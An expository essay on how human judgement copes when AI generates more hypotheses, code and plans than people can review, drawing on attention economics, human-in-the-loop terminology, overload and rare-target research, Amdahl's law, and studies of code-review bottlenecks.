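# Human judgement when AI produces more than people can assess

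## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now produce scientific hypotheses, engineering designs, computer code and business plans faster than people can read, compare or test them. Researchers in several fields study what part people should still play in choosing among these ideas. Psychologists study how people judge when they have too much to read, and human-factors engineers study how people and automatic systems share a task. Economists and lawyers ask who in an organisation may decide, and who is liable when the decision turns out badly. Researchers across these fields often use the same terms, especially "human in the loop", for different arrangements.

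Suppose a laboratory working on antibiotic resistance receives 1,000 hypotheses from an AI system. Its staff have time to read about 50 carefully and can test one. Each hypothesis is a candidate, which here means any one of the ideas, designs or plans that somebody has to choose from. The numbers are invented, but the situation is close to one that already exists. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Evans (2026) invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to judge hypotheses that AI language models had written from the puzzles in those papers.

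Suppose the laboratory tests hypothesis 412, and its head reports that a human made the decision. That could mean the head read fifty candidates and preferred this one, or signed a form that listed only number 412.

### Why attention runs short

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the laboratory's difficulty long before AI systems could cause it. His essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" appeared in Greenberger (1971), *Computers, communications, and the public interest*, among lectures from symposia held between September 1969 and May 1970. Simon began with neighbours whose pair of rabbits had multiplied. Whether a place is rich in rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is to feed them, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. In the same way, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of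 information creates a poverty of attention", a line quoted with its context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015).

The less famous parts of the essay matter more to the laboratory. Simon held that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient, so it is not enough to count the resources used to produce and send it. He also gave a test for any new machine or department: it saves attention for the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more than it gives out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A system that writes 1,000 hypotheses fails this test however good the hypotheses are. A system that reads 1,000 and passes on 50 meets it, but saves attention only by withholding the rest. Simon acknowledged this in a passage that *Information and Attention* reproduces, where he said the crucial question is how much information such a system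 allows to be withheld from everyone else. In the laboratory, nobody else reads the other 950 hypotheses, so whoever or whatever runs the filter has taken over a large part of the decision.

By October 2026, the supply side of Simon's problem had grown to a new scale. An unreleased OpenAI model, given about 4,000 open problems in mathematics, had produced 722 manuscripts. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes review and correction as the work that now limits the pace of research. When an idea needs a physical test, the test still costs about as much as before, while the idea costs almost nothing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that automated ideation will only move the backlog to the laboratory without deeper changes to how scientific resources are allocated.

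### The steps of a decision

Someone sets an aim before anyone compares hypotheses. The laboratory might want a result that could reach patients within five years, or one that would cast doubt on the accepted theory of how resistance spreads. The AI system then generates its 1,000 candidates, and screening cuts them to a shortlist of 50. The final choice commits the laboratory to testing one candidate. Someone with authority over funding or safety rules authorises the experiment, and the staff then run it and work out what the result supports.

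A person can control one of these steps without controlling the others. A laboratory head who sets the aim and delegates the rest shapes all the later work without seeing any of the hypotheses. A technician who runs the experiment may not know why the laboratory chose it.

Screening is the easiest step to overlook. If the screen picked at random, the best of the 1,000 candidates would have a 5% chance of reaching the shortlist, and in the other 95% of cases even a careful final choice could not recover it. A decent screen does much better, but a reader of the shortlist cannot easily tell how much better, because most of the evidence is among the 950 rejected candidates. The staff could skim all 1,000 instead, but they would risk information overload, in which more arrives than a judge can process in the time available and decisions get worse.

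Screening hypotheses itself requires judgement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) starts from the observation that many generated hypotheses are worthless and gives a long list of things to check: whether the idea is new, whether it fits well-supported knowledge, how specific its predictions are, whether its mechanism is plausible, and whether any affordable and ethical experiment could distinguish it from its rivals. A bold hypothesis may do well on novelty and badly on fit with existing knowledge, so somebody has to decide how much each counts, even if only by accepting a default setting.

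DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes a larger case of the same kind. He supposes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that can be done on a computer, and asks what would then hold science back. In his hypothetical example, teams of AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment, and simulations cut these to 40. The people who run a research programme pick six to synthesise, but only two fit the available instrument schedule. The final selection therefore depends on the simulations, those people and the schedule.

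In DeBardeleben's account, selection happens first when the programme divides machine effort among searches and analyses, and again when a few of the resulting proposals get facility time or a human reader. He thinks programmes can search broadly by computer because a mistake there does comparatively little harm, whereas nobody can recover wasted time on an instrument. This seems right for bad candidates that slip through, but it is much less clear for good candidates that drop out, because losing the best composition at the simulation stage does as much harm as losing it later, and people are less likely to notice. DeBardeleben sees part of this danger. He says every surviving project may look plausible on its own while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, and he wants programmes to keep some room for work that could expose it.

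*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes a similar division of labour inside companies. It splits a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which to carry out), implementation and monitoring. Fama and Jensen argued that when the people who initiate and implement decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to others. An AI system loses nothing when the test of its hypothesis fails, so this reasoning lends some support to leaving ratification to others. How much support is debatable, because Fama and Jensen were concerned with managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense. If a system is merely mistaken about biology, the remedy is to give ratification to whoever makes fewer mistakes, human or AI.

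### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" has more than one origin, which helps to explain why people who use the term misunderstand each other. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. In the laboratory, these would be three different employees: a safety officer, a director, and someone who scores hypotheses to improve next month's batch but has no say over whether number 412 goes ahead.

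In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify the human's role by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person has approved or chosen it, and Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and they compare this person to a switch. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect.

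A single laboratory rule can decide which of these applies. If a robotic bench waits for the head's signature, the head is in the loop. If the bench starts on Friday unless the head objects, the head is on the loop, and the experiment goes ahead if the head is ill that week and doesn't respond. Older descriptions of automation make this difference look small. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. On the scale it uses, the computer at level 5 carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux object that the move from level 5 to level 6, which the scale presents as one more step, changes the person's role in kind.

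The label also depends on which process it describes. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The driver can do nothing during the braking, but somebody may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as a form of on-the-loop control. The laboratory is also a mixed case. If the AI system screens and the head signs, a human is in the loop for the experiment. People control the screening only through the criteria they wrote and any sampling they do of the rejects.

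The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not describe how well the person does the job. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is still in the loop, since nothing would happen without the click, but Baum and Laux deny that this rubber-stamping counts as oversight. They think that a prepared and attentive person on the loop can give better protection than an inattentive person in the loop. This matters in practice because many organisations expect to change from one arrangement to the other. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a gradual move to a human on the loop. One, who worked on defence surveillance, faced a legal obstacle because the law in their country requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

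### Approving one proposal, choosing among many

Even a person who is in the loop may have very little to decide. Suppose the AI system both writes and ranks the hypotheses, and sends the head only number 412 with the case for it. The head can approve or reject it, which is enough to stop an experiment that is dangerous or that another group did last year. But the head can't discover that number 87 was better without seeing it. A hypothesis that looks good alone can look dull beside a rival, and only someone who sees both can find that out.

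The distinction is less clear when the head may refuse a candidate and ask for another. A head who refuses two candidates and accepts the third has in effect chosen among three, seen in an order the system set. Reaching the last candidate on a shortlist of 50 would take 49 refusals, and few people would keep going that long.

Fama and Jensen's term "ratification" does not distinguish choosing among candidates from approving a single one. They define it as the choice of which initiatives to implement, which fits both a board that compares five projects and a board that approves one without discussion. "Human in the loop" is ambiguous in the same way. DeBardeleben reports that when researchers evaluated Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system in which agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, experts chose which proposals received laboratory time. The experts made a full choice among candidates,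 though the system had already ranked them. The claim that "an expert approved the experiment" could describe that arrangement or one that gave the expert far less choice.

### Accuracy, aims and accountability

People who want a human to make the final choice may have quite different reasons for it, and the reasons call for different evidence.

Whether the head or an AI judge picks more accurately is a question of fact. One could give both the same 1,000 hypotheses, test a good number of each one's picks, and see whose picks hold up more often. The answer may well vary between fields, and it may change with the next model.

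Accuracy in that sense doesn't settle what the laboratory should try to find. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* separates the probability of a hypothesis from its importance, because a conservative idea may be likely but trivial and a radical one unlikely but transformative. Suppose hypothesis 412 has a 60% chance of surviving its test and hypothesis 87 has a 5% chance. If we count a success with 412 as worth 1, testing it has an expected value of 0.6. Testing 87 has an expected value of 0.5 if a success with it is worth ten times as much, and 1.0 if it is worth twenty times as much. The two tests are equally valuable at a ratio of twelve, so two judges who agree on both probabilities can still disagree about which hypothesis to test.

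So someone has to set the aims and weigh the values, whoever does the predicting. DeBardeleben takes this point from Alvin Weinberg, who described setting priorities in science as depending on the values people use to decide which competent, feasible work deserves support. On this view, automated selection writes such values into a ranking rule, where they can shape a whole research programme. An AI system might predict quite well what ratio the head of the laboratory would name, but better prediction cannot settle whether that ratio should count rather than the funder's or the patients'.

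Someone must also answer for the result, whether by explaining a wasted year to the funder or by bearing the consequences if the experiment harms someone. DeBardeleben holds that present AI systems cannot fill this role. He argues that accountability works by making the misuse of authority affect the future of whoever misused it, and that engineers can shape a system's behaviour without giving it any such stake. He therefore wants every consequential action to have a named owner within the institution, even when no person selected the steps that led to it. The head can answer for the test of number 412 without having picked it, much as a hospital director answers for operations that other people perform. But the head needs some real means of judging whether the selection process works, because otherwise the named owner is only a convenient person to blame.

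The answers can differ. An AI judge could be best at picking while the funder sets the aim and the head is accountable for the outcome. In that case, the head's accountability would not justify overruling the AI judge's pick on a hunch, and a good record at picking would not qualify the AI judge to decide what a cure is worth.

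## What information overload does to a person who judges

Suppose a careful reading of one hypothesis takes 20 minutes. The laboratory's staff can then read 50 hypotheses in about 17 hours, but reading all 1,000 would take 333 hours. If they have only 17 hours and look at all 1,000, they can spend about one minute on each.

*A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviews 97 articles from management research, which define overload in several ways. In the classic definition, overload occurs when a task demands more information processing than a person has the capacity to do. Researchers often measure both demand and capacity in time. If n candidates each need t minutes and the judge has T minutes, overload begins when n × t is greater than T. The laboratory exceeds that limit by a factor of twenty. Both demand and capacity can vary. Novel or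 ambiguous material takes longer to process than familiar material, and a fairly heavy load can raise a person's capacity up to a point.

The definition usually comes with a prediction, known as the inverted U-curve, that more information improves decisions up to some point and then makes them worse. In an experiment that Chewning and Harrell published in 1990, people used financial indicators to judge whether companies were heading for distress. Some used more indicators as the supply grew. Others used fewer when the supply rose from six to eight and did not notice the change, so asking judges whether they feel overloaded is a poor test of overload.

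The laboratory cannot use the inverted U curve to work out exactly where to stop adding information. In some experiments, the quality of judgements kept rising with more information and fell only under time pressure. *Informational stress in cognitive systems* (2026) treats the curve as a qualitative guide whose shape depends on the task, the person and the kind of demand.

### Problems that resemble overload

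Choice overload comes from the number of options, and it can occur even when there is little to read. A shopper may walk away from 24 jams although the labels would take a minute to compare. A director who must approve a single 2,000-page plan by tomorrow has too much information but no other plans to compare it with. Studies of choice overload mostly measure whether people choose at all and how satisfied they are afterwards, rather than how well they choose.

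Boredom occurs at the other end of the curve, where the task demands too little. A technician who watches a robotic bench for eight hours while nothing goes wrong has capacity to spare but may stop paying attention, and giving them less to do would probably make this worse. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

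A shorter list and more time won't help a judge who lacks expertise much, but they should help an overloaded expert. Yet even experts are inconsistent when they have little to read. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas related to their own fields, and then another seven some weeks later. One idea appeared in both sets, and the researchers' two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's score had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change clearly exceeded noise. Faculty members showed no detectable difference from junior researchers, and the idea's place in the list did not seem to matter. Seven ideas is hardly an overload, so a laboratory should expect roughly this much noise even before volume makes judgement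 worse.

### Less time and quicker cues

Most directly, a judge with more candidates has less time for each. In one minute a biologist can see what a hypothesis is about, but can't check whether its mechanism contradicts a known result. Volume makes comparing candidates even harder than reading them, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. Fifty hypotheses make 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. A judge who wants to see rivals side by side will see only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

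*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) draws on older psychological research to describe how overloaded evaluators analyse less and rely more on cues they can take in quickly: how smoothly a text reads, how expert its source seems and whether it seems coherent at first glance. These cues have some value, since a respected immunologist's idea about immunology is probably better than average. They do harm when they no longer reflect quality, or when they count against a particular kind of good idea.

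### Misses when good candidates are rare

A system that writes more hypotheses doesn't necessarily write more good ones. If only one in 1,000 is worth testing, the reader should reject almost all of them, and people who get used to rejecting hypotheses tend to miss a good one when it appears.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, and the experimenters varied how often one was present. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

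Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of expert mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. They missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a session where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. People miss still rarer targets more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyses millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If only one hypothesis in 1,000 were good, good hypotheses would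 fall in the rarest group.

Searchers might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to distinguish between these explanations. Rarity made people demand much more evidence but did not reliably change their ability to discriminate. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true effect on the evidence people demand is probably somewhat smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results.

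Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reader recognises 90% of good hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. Given 1,000 hypotheses, only one of them good, this reader passes about 50 bad ones. If the reader became strict enough to pass only 1% of bad hypotheses, about ten would get through, and the laboratory would avoid about 40 pointless follow-ups. But if the reader's ability to tell good hypotheses from bad stayed the same, the risk of missing the good one would rise from 10% to about 27% under the standard model. Whether the stricter standard is worthwhile depends on what a follow-up costs and how valuable a discovery is.

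It is unclear how far results about searching pictures apply to reading hypotheses. A bag either contains a gun or doesn't, but hypotheses can be more or less promising. If the reader must rank the hypotheses or choose exactly 50, a stricter standard does no harm by itself, because it doesn't change their order. But people searching pictures also give up at some point, and a reader who stops early can miss promising hypotheses even when the task is to rank them.

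Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. People who judge hypotheses may wait months for a result, and they never get one for those they reject. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to accept borderline cases as clear ones become rare. A head who sees few good hypotheses might therefore start passing mediocre ones.

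Simple remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found more rare targets only when the group inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

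### Novel projects in front of busy panels

We can learn little from experiments with pictures about original ideas, which may be the ones a laboratory most wants to find. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examines such ideas at a large engineering consultancy. Between 2006 and 2008 its employees submitted 556 research proposals to internal panels, which could grant all, part or none of the money requested. A panel had an average of 44 proposals to consider at a time, and sometimes as many as 118. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many of its possible pairs of technical keywords had never appeared together in the firm's records of staff expertise.

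Panels gave the largest share of the requested money to moderately novel projects. The share declined for more novel projects, which made up 39% of the proposals. When a panel had more to read than usual, the share peaked at a lower level of novelty and fell more steeply beyond it. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that a familiar project is easy to judge, whereas a novel one needs discussion and perhaps more evidence, which a busy panel has no time for.

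The same data offer weak evidence that fatigue makes judges less supportive of novel projects. For one panel, the researchers knew the order in which its members had discussed 267 proposals. Novel projects did worse the later they came up, while proposals in general did not and may even have done slightly better. The published coefficients imply that a late slot reduced support only for roughly the most novel sixth of projects. Discussion order can't separate tiredness from a wish to finish, but either would count against the proposals that take the most effort to understand.

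This study has an advantage over most research on selection because it includes the proposals that the panels rejected. But it covers one firm and mostly small projects, and Criscuolo and colleagues could not observe how the projects turned out, so the busy panels may have turned down good ideas or avoided some expensive mistakes. A fuller agenda also means more competition for the budget, which might count against unusual projects even if the panel had unlimited time, although the analysis adjusts for the money left. The results do show that a panel's willingness to fund novel projects varied with how much else it had to read.

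### Fluent text and the dislike of novelty

De Freitas and colleagues fit such findings into a "human bottleneck" framework. They argue that many limits on innovation come from how people think and work together, and they ask whether generative AI loosens or tightens those limits at each stage, from having ideas to learning from the market.

People who screen ideas start with an aversion to novelty. Even those who say they want creative ideas tend to associate originality with impracticality and risk. Information load makes screeners fall back on this aversion sooner but does not by itself favour novel or conventional ideas, so De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a "capacity multiplier". Panels that work together for a long time also come to share unstated assumptions about what looks promising, which an AI screener trained on their past decisions would copy.

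On this account, generative AI makes screening harder partly because it produces more ideas, which adds to the load on the people judging them and makes them rely more on the old aversion. It also makes screening harder because language models write smoothly about almost anything, and people tend to take ease of reading as a sign of merit. Clear writing used to take effort, so it was some evidence that the writer had thought the idea through, but it is now much weaker evidence.

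The damage fluency does should depend on who wrote the hypotheses. If one system wrote all 1,000, they are about equally polished, so polish can't do much to favour one over another. It may still make the whole batch look better than it is and lead the head to test a hypothesis when none deserves it. In a pool that mixes human and AI proposals, polish gives the AI proposals an unearned advantage. De Freitas and colleagues suggest hiding who wrote each idea and putting all the ideas into a common format before anyone scores them, which should help most in a mixed pool.

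If overloaded judges favour fluent writing and avoid novelty, they will probably choose well-written conventional ideas, which language models produce in large numbers by default. This prediction is plausible, but the framework is based on earlier research, not a new experiment. Its claim about load and novelty cites Criscuolo and colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

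### Whether more options always do harm

*When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000) reports the best-known evidence that having more options can make people less likely to choose any of them. A tasting table in a California grocery shop offered either 24 jams or 6. Of the people who passed, 60% stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. That is about 2 buyers per hundred passers-by for the large display and 12 for the small one. In another of the paper's experiments, students could write an optional essay for extra credit. More of them did so when they had 6 topics to choose from than when they had 30, and their essays were slightly better.

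Later experiments did not consistently repeat the result. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. But the results varied a great deal, and extra options harmed people in some experiments and helped them in others. So more options do not generally do harm, and it is more useful to ask when they do.

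Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results and found four conditions that make harm from having many options more likely. Harm is more likely when the task is difficult, for instance because time is short, when the options are hard to compare and none is clearly better than the rest, when the chooser is unsure what they want, and when they have to commit to one option rather than just browse.

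The laboratory's head meets all four conditions. The head faces a deadline, and the hypotheses trade plausibility against importance in different ways. The head may not have decided how much more a radical success is worth than a safe one, and has to choose one hypothesis for the only available test. An engineer who wants the fastest of 1,000 programs that all pass the same reliable tests is in a much better position, because the aim is clear, a computer can measure speed, and the extra candidates can only help. Neither meta-analysis settles how accurate the head will be, because most of the experiments measured satisfaction, regret or willingness to choose, and choices such as which jam to buy have no correct answer.

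### Ignoring the surplus

A judge with too much to read can also stop reading, so on one view judges cause their own overload. If the laboratory draws 50 hypotheses at random and deletes the rest, its staff are no worse off than if the system had written only 50.

Reading a random sample works if the extra candidates are as good as the others, but often they aren't when candidates become easy to produce. Suppose researchers used to write 50 proposals a year, five of them good, and AI now adds 950 more, five of them also good. The number of good proposals has doubled, but a random 50 now contains an average of 0.5 good ones, down from five. The staff could read only the original 50 if they can still tell which those are.

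Checking a small sample can fail for other reasons. If the system has ranked a list, the top 50 items are not a random sample, and they may be near-duplicates. Some work can't be sampled usefully because its parts depend on each other. For example, a 1,000-page plan may be unsound even if the 50 pages someone checks are sound.

Other judges have a duty to review everything. The panels that Criscuolo and colleagues studied owed every applicant a decision and feedback, so they couldn't discard half of the applications unread. An engineer responsible for a program's safety has a similar problem, because the unread lines will run with the rest. The laboratory doesn't owe its AI system a reply, so it can discard hypotheses more freely than a funding body can discard applications.

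The head may still be reluctant to keep only a random 50, for fear of throwing away the best hypothesis. The fear has some basis, because a random 50 will probably miss it. De Freitas and colleagues describe the search for ideas as a search for outliers, in which one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones. A rival group may later succeed with a hypothesis the head deleted, and the head would have to explain that to the funder. So the head may decide to skim all 1,000, at one minute each. Whether that finds better hypotheses than reading 50 carefully depends on how much accuracy the head loses by skimming.

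## When production outruns checking

Even if the laboratory's head never tired and never misread a hypothesis, the laboratory could still test only one of the 1,000. It has a checking bottleneck, so however much the AI system produces, the process can go no faster than staff and instruments can review or test the output. Checking here includes looking for a flaw in an argument, reading a colleague's code, and waiting for a culture of bacteria to grow so that it can be counted.

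### How a slow step limits the whole

Suppose one project takes the laboratory 100 working days. The staff spend 40 days reading, forming hypotheses, planning and analysing results, and 60 days growing bacteria and running the test. If an AI system makes the first kind of work ten times faster, those 40 days become 4, and the whole project takes 64 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast. If the AI system did that work instantly, the project would still take 60 days, which is about 1.67 times as fast.

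More generally, let s be the share of the original time that goes to a step nobody speeds up, and let everything else become k times faster. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is s + (1 − s)/k, and the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the term (1 − s)/k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the laboratory, s is 0.6, so the limit is 1.67. Halving the time at the bench would raise the limit to 3.3, but no improvement in writing hypotheses could raise it.

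The formula gives the time for one project, but it gives the number of projects per year only if staff can move from one step to another. If forming hypotheses takes no time and everyone can run tests, the laboratory can spend all 100 days on testing and finish 1.67 projects instead of one. If the people who form hypotheses can't run tests, the laboratory finishes no more projects than before and the extra hypotheses go untested.

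The formula also assumes that the slow step takes as long per project as before, but AI can change that. If AI-written hypotheses are harder to test and testing takes 75 days instead of 60, the project takes 79 days and the saving falls from 36 days to 21. But if the hypotheses are better, fewer tests fail. A laboratory that needs five tests per discovery instead of ten makes discoveries twice as fast even if each test takes as long as before, because 1/s limits the number of tests, not what the laboratory learns from each.

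### Much more code, a little more software

Each stage of software development leaves a dated record, so economists can measure where extra output is held up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined Microsoft's data on who used AI tools with the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

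The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that finish a task by themselves. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
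| Pull requests (requests to review and merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (new versions for users) | 1.3 |

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the contrast when it compares a 180% rise in commits with a 30% rise in releases. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work by themselves, because those agents cannot release software. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, still far more than 30%. A release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

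Developers might adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. Any remaining bias would probably do more to inflate the figures for code than to explain why so little of the code reached users.

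Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output that arrives at a stage and the human effort at that stage. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so ten extra car bodies make no extra cars without extra engines. At a very high elasticity, one input can replace the other, as a gas heater can replace an electric one. An elasticity of 0.25 is much closer to the car example. If human effort doubled in price relative to AI output, a firm minimizing its costs would use only about 19% more AI output for each hour of human effort.

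With an elasticity this low, even unlimited code would increase output by only a limited amount. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output initially grows when it receives 1% more from the stage before. If the elasticity σ is below 1 and human effort stays the same, unlimited input multiplies the stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). For σ = 0.25, the exponent is −1/3, so the gain is at most 26% if θ is 0.5 and 115% if θ is 0.9. If σ were 0.5, the limit would be 1/(1 − θ), which has the same form as the simple formula, 1/s. The estimated elasticity is lower than 0.5, so it implies a tighter limit than the simple formula does.

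This does not prove that human reviewers hold the software back. Demirer and colleagues assume in their model that AI output is useless until a person reviews it, except where AI takes over a stage completely. They also infer the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* leaves open whether the gains shrink because of something fundamental in software engineering or because organisations haven't yet adapted. If the cause is slow adaptation, the elasticity should rise as organisations adapt.

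Users may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one. People's total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data don't show which.

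### How firms responded

Public GitHub records leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead uses company data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), the November version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

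After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 44% more lines of code and submitted 35.7% more pull requests. They completed only 13.7% more tasks in the firm's tracking system, and that increase was borderline statistically significant. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approved, with increases in both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself.

Unlike the laboratory with a fixed bench, firms increased their checking capacity. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Firms can keep shifting labour this way for some time. If review took a fifth of engineers' time at the start, moving everyone into it would multiply capacity by five, which is 1/s again. In practice firms would reach a limit earlier, because 82.8% of reviews came from somebody who already knew the code, and a firm can't quickly hire people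 who do.

The number of pull requests can't explain the delay by itself either. Review labour grew by more than pull requests did, so reviewers had slightly more time for each one. If the requests had been as easy to review as before, approval should not have slowed. Each request probably needed more work. In the August version of the paper, reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision, and in Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of what reaches the reviewer as well as increase the amount.

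Reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. Woodruff had claimed a few days earlier that overloaded reviewers start approving everything, and withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The results are encouraging, but Woodruff points out that firms that pay to track their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code.

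Discussing an early version, Jellyfish suggested other reasons for the small rise in finished work. Engineers may use the time they save to add tests or repair old code, and cautious firms may use AI mostly for low-risk maintenance. The longer reviews make the bottleneck explanation more likely but don't rule these out.

The effect also seems to be growing. The August version, with data up to March 2026, ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but the November estimate is above that. This may be partly because the set of firms differs slightly between the versions, but firms may also be learning to get more of the extra code into use.

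### Hypotheses that wait for a test

AI seems to save scientists time on some tasks while untested ideas pile up. For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a team from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the share at nearly half.

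Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would allow about 18% more work if every part of the job sped up in proportion. The backlogs suggest that the speedup was uneven. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to experiments and validation, and the researchers also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

A growing backlog matters only if it contains better hypotheses than the ones that get tested, and a survey can't show whether it does. The survey also relies on the researchers' own impressions of how much time they saved and how their backlogs changed.

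Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) offers an explanation for such backlogs. It starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances when people propose conjectures and try to refute them. AI agents have made conjectures abundant and cheap, but refuting them is still slow and expensive because it takes instruments, materials and institutions. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, since a computer can check a formal proof or score a program. In materials science, by contrast, AI can search a huge number of candidate catalysts, but somebody still has to make the best one and measure it.

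One of its examples comes from research on antibiotic resistance. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs pass on resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days, the system returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own explanation first.

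Comparing two days with a decade overstates the time the team would have saved, because the team also had to show that the explanation was right. If the necessary experiments took four of the ten years, having the correct hypothesis on the first day would have made the project at most 2.5 times as fast. That would still be a large saving, and Google DeepMind says only that the insight would have saved years.

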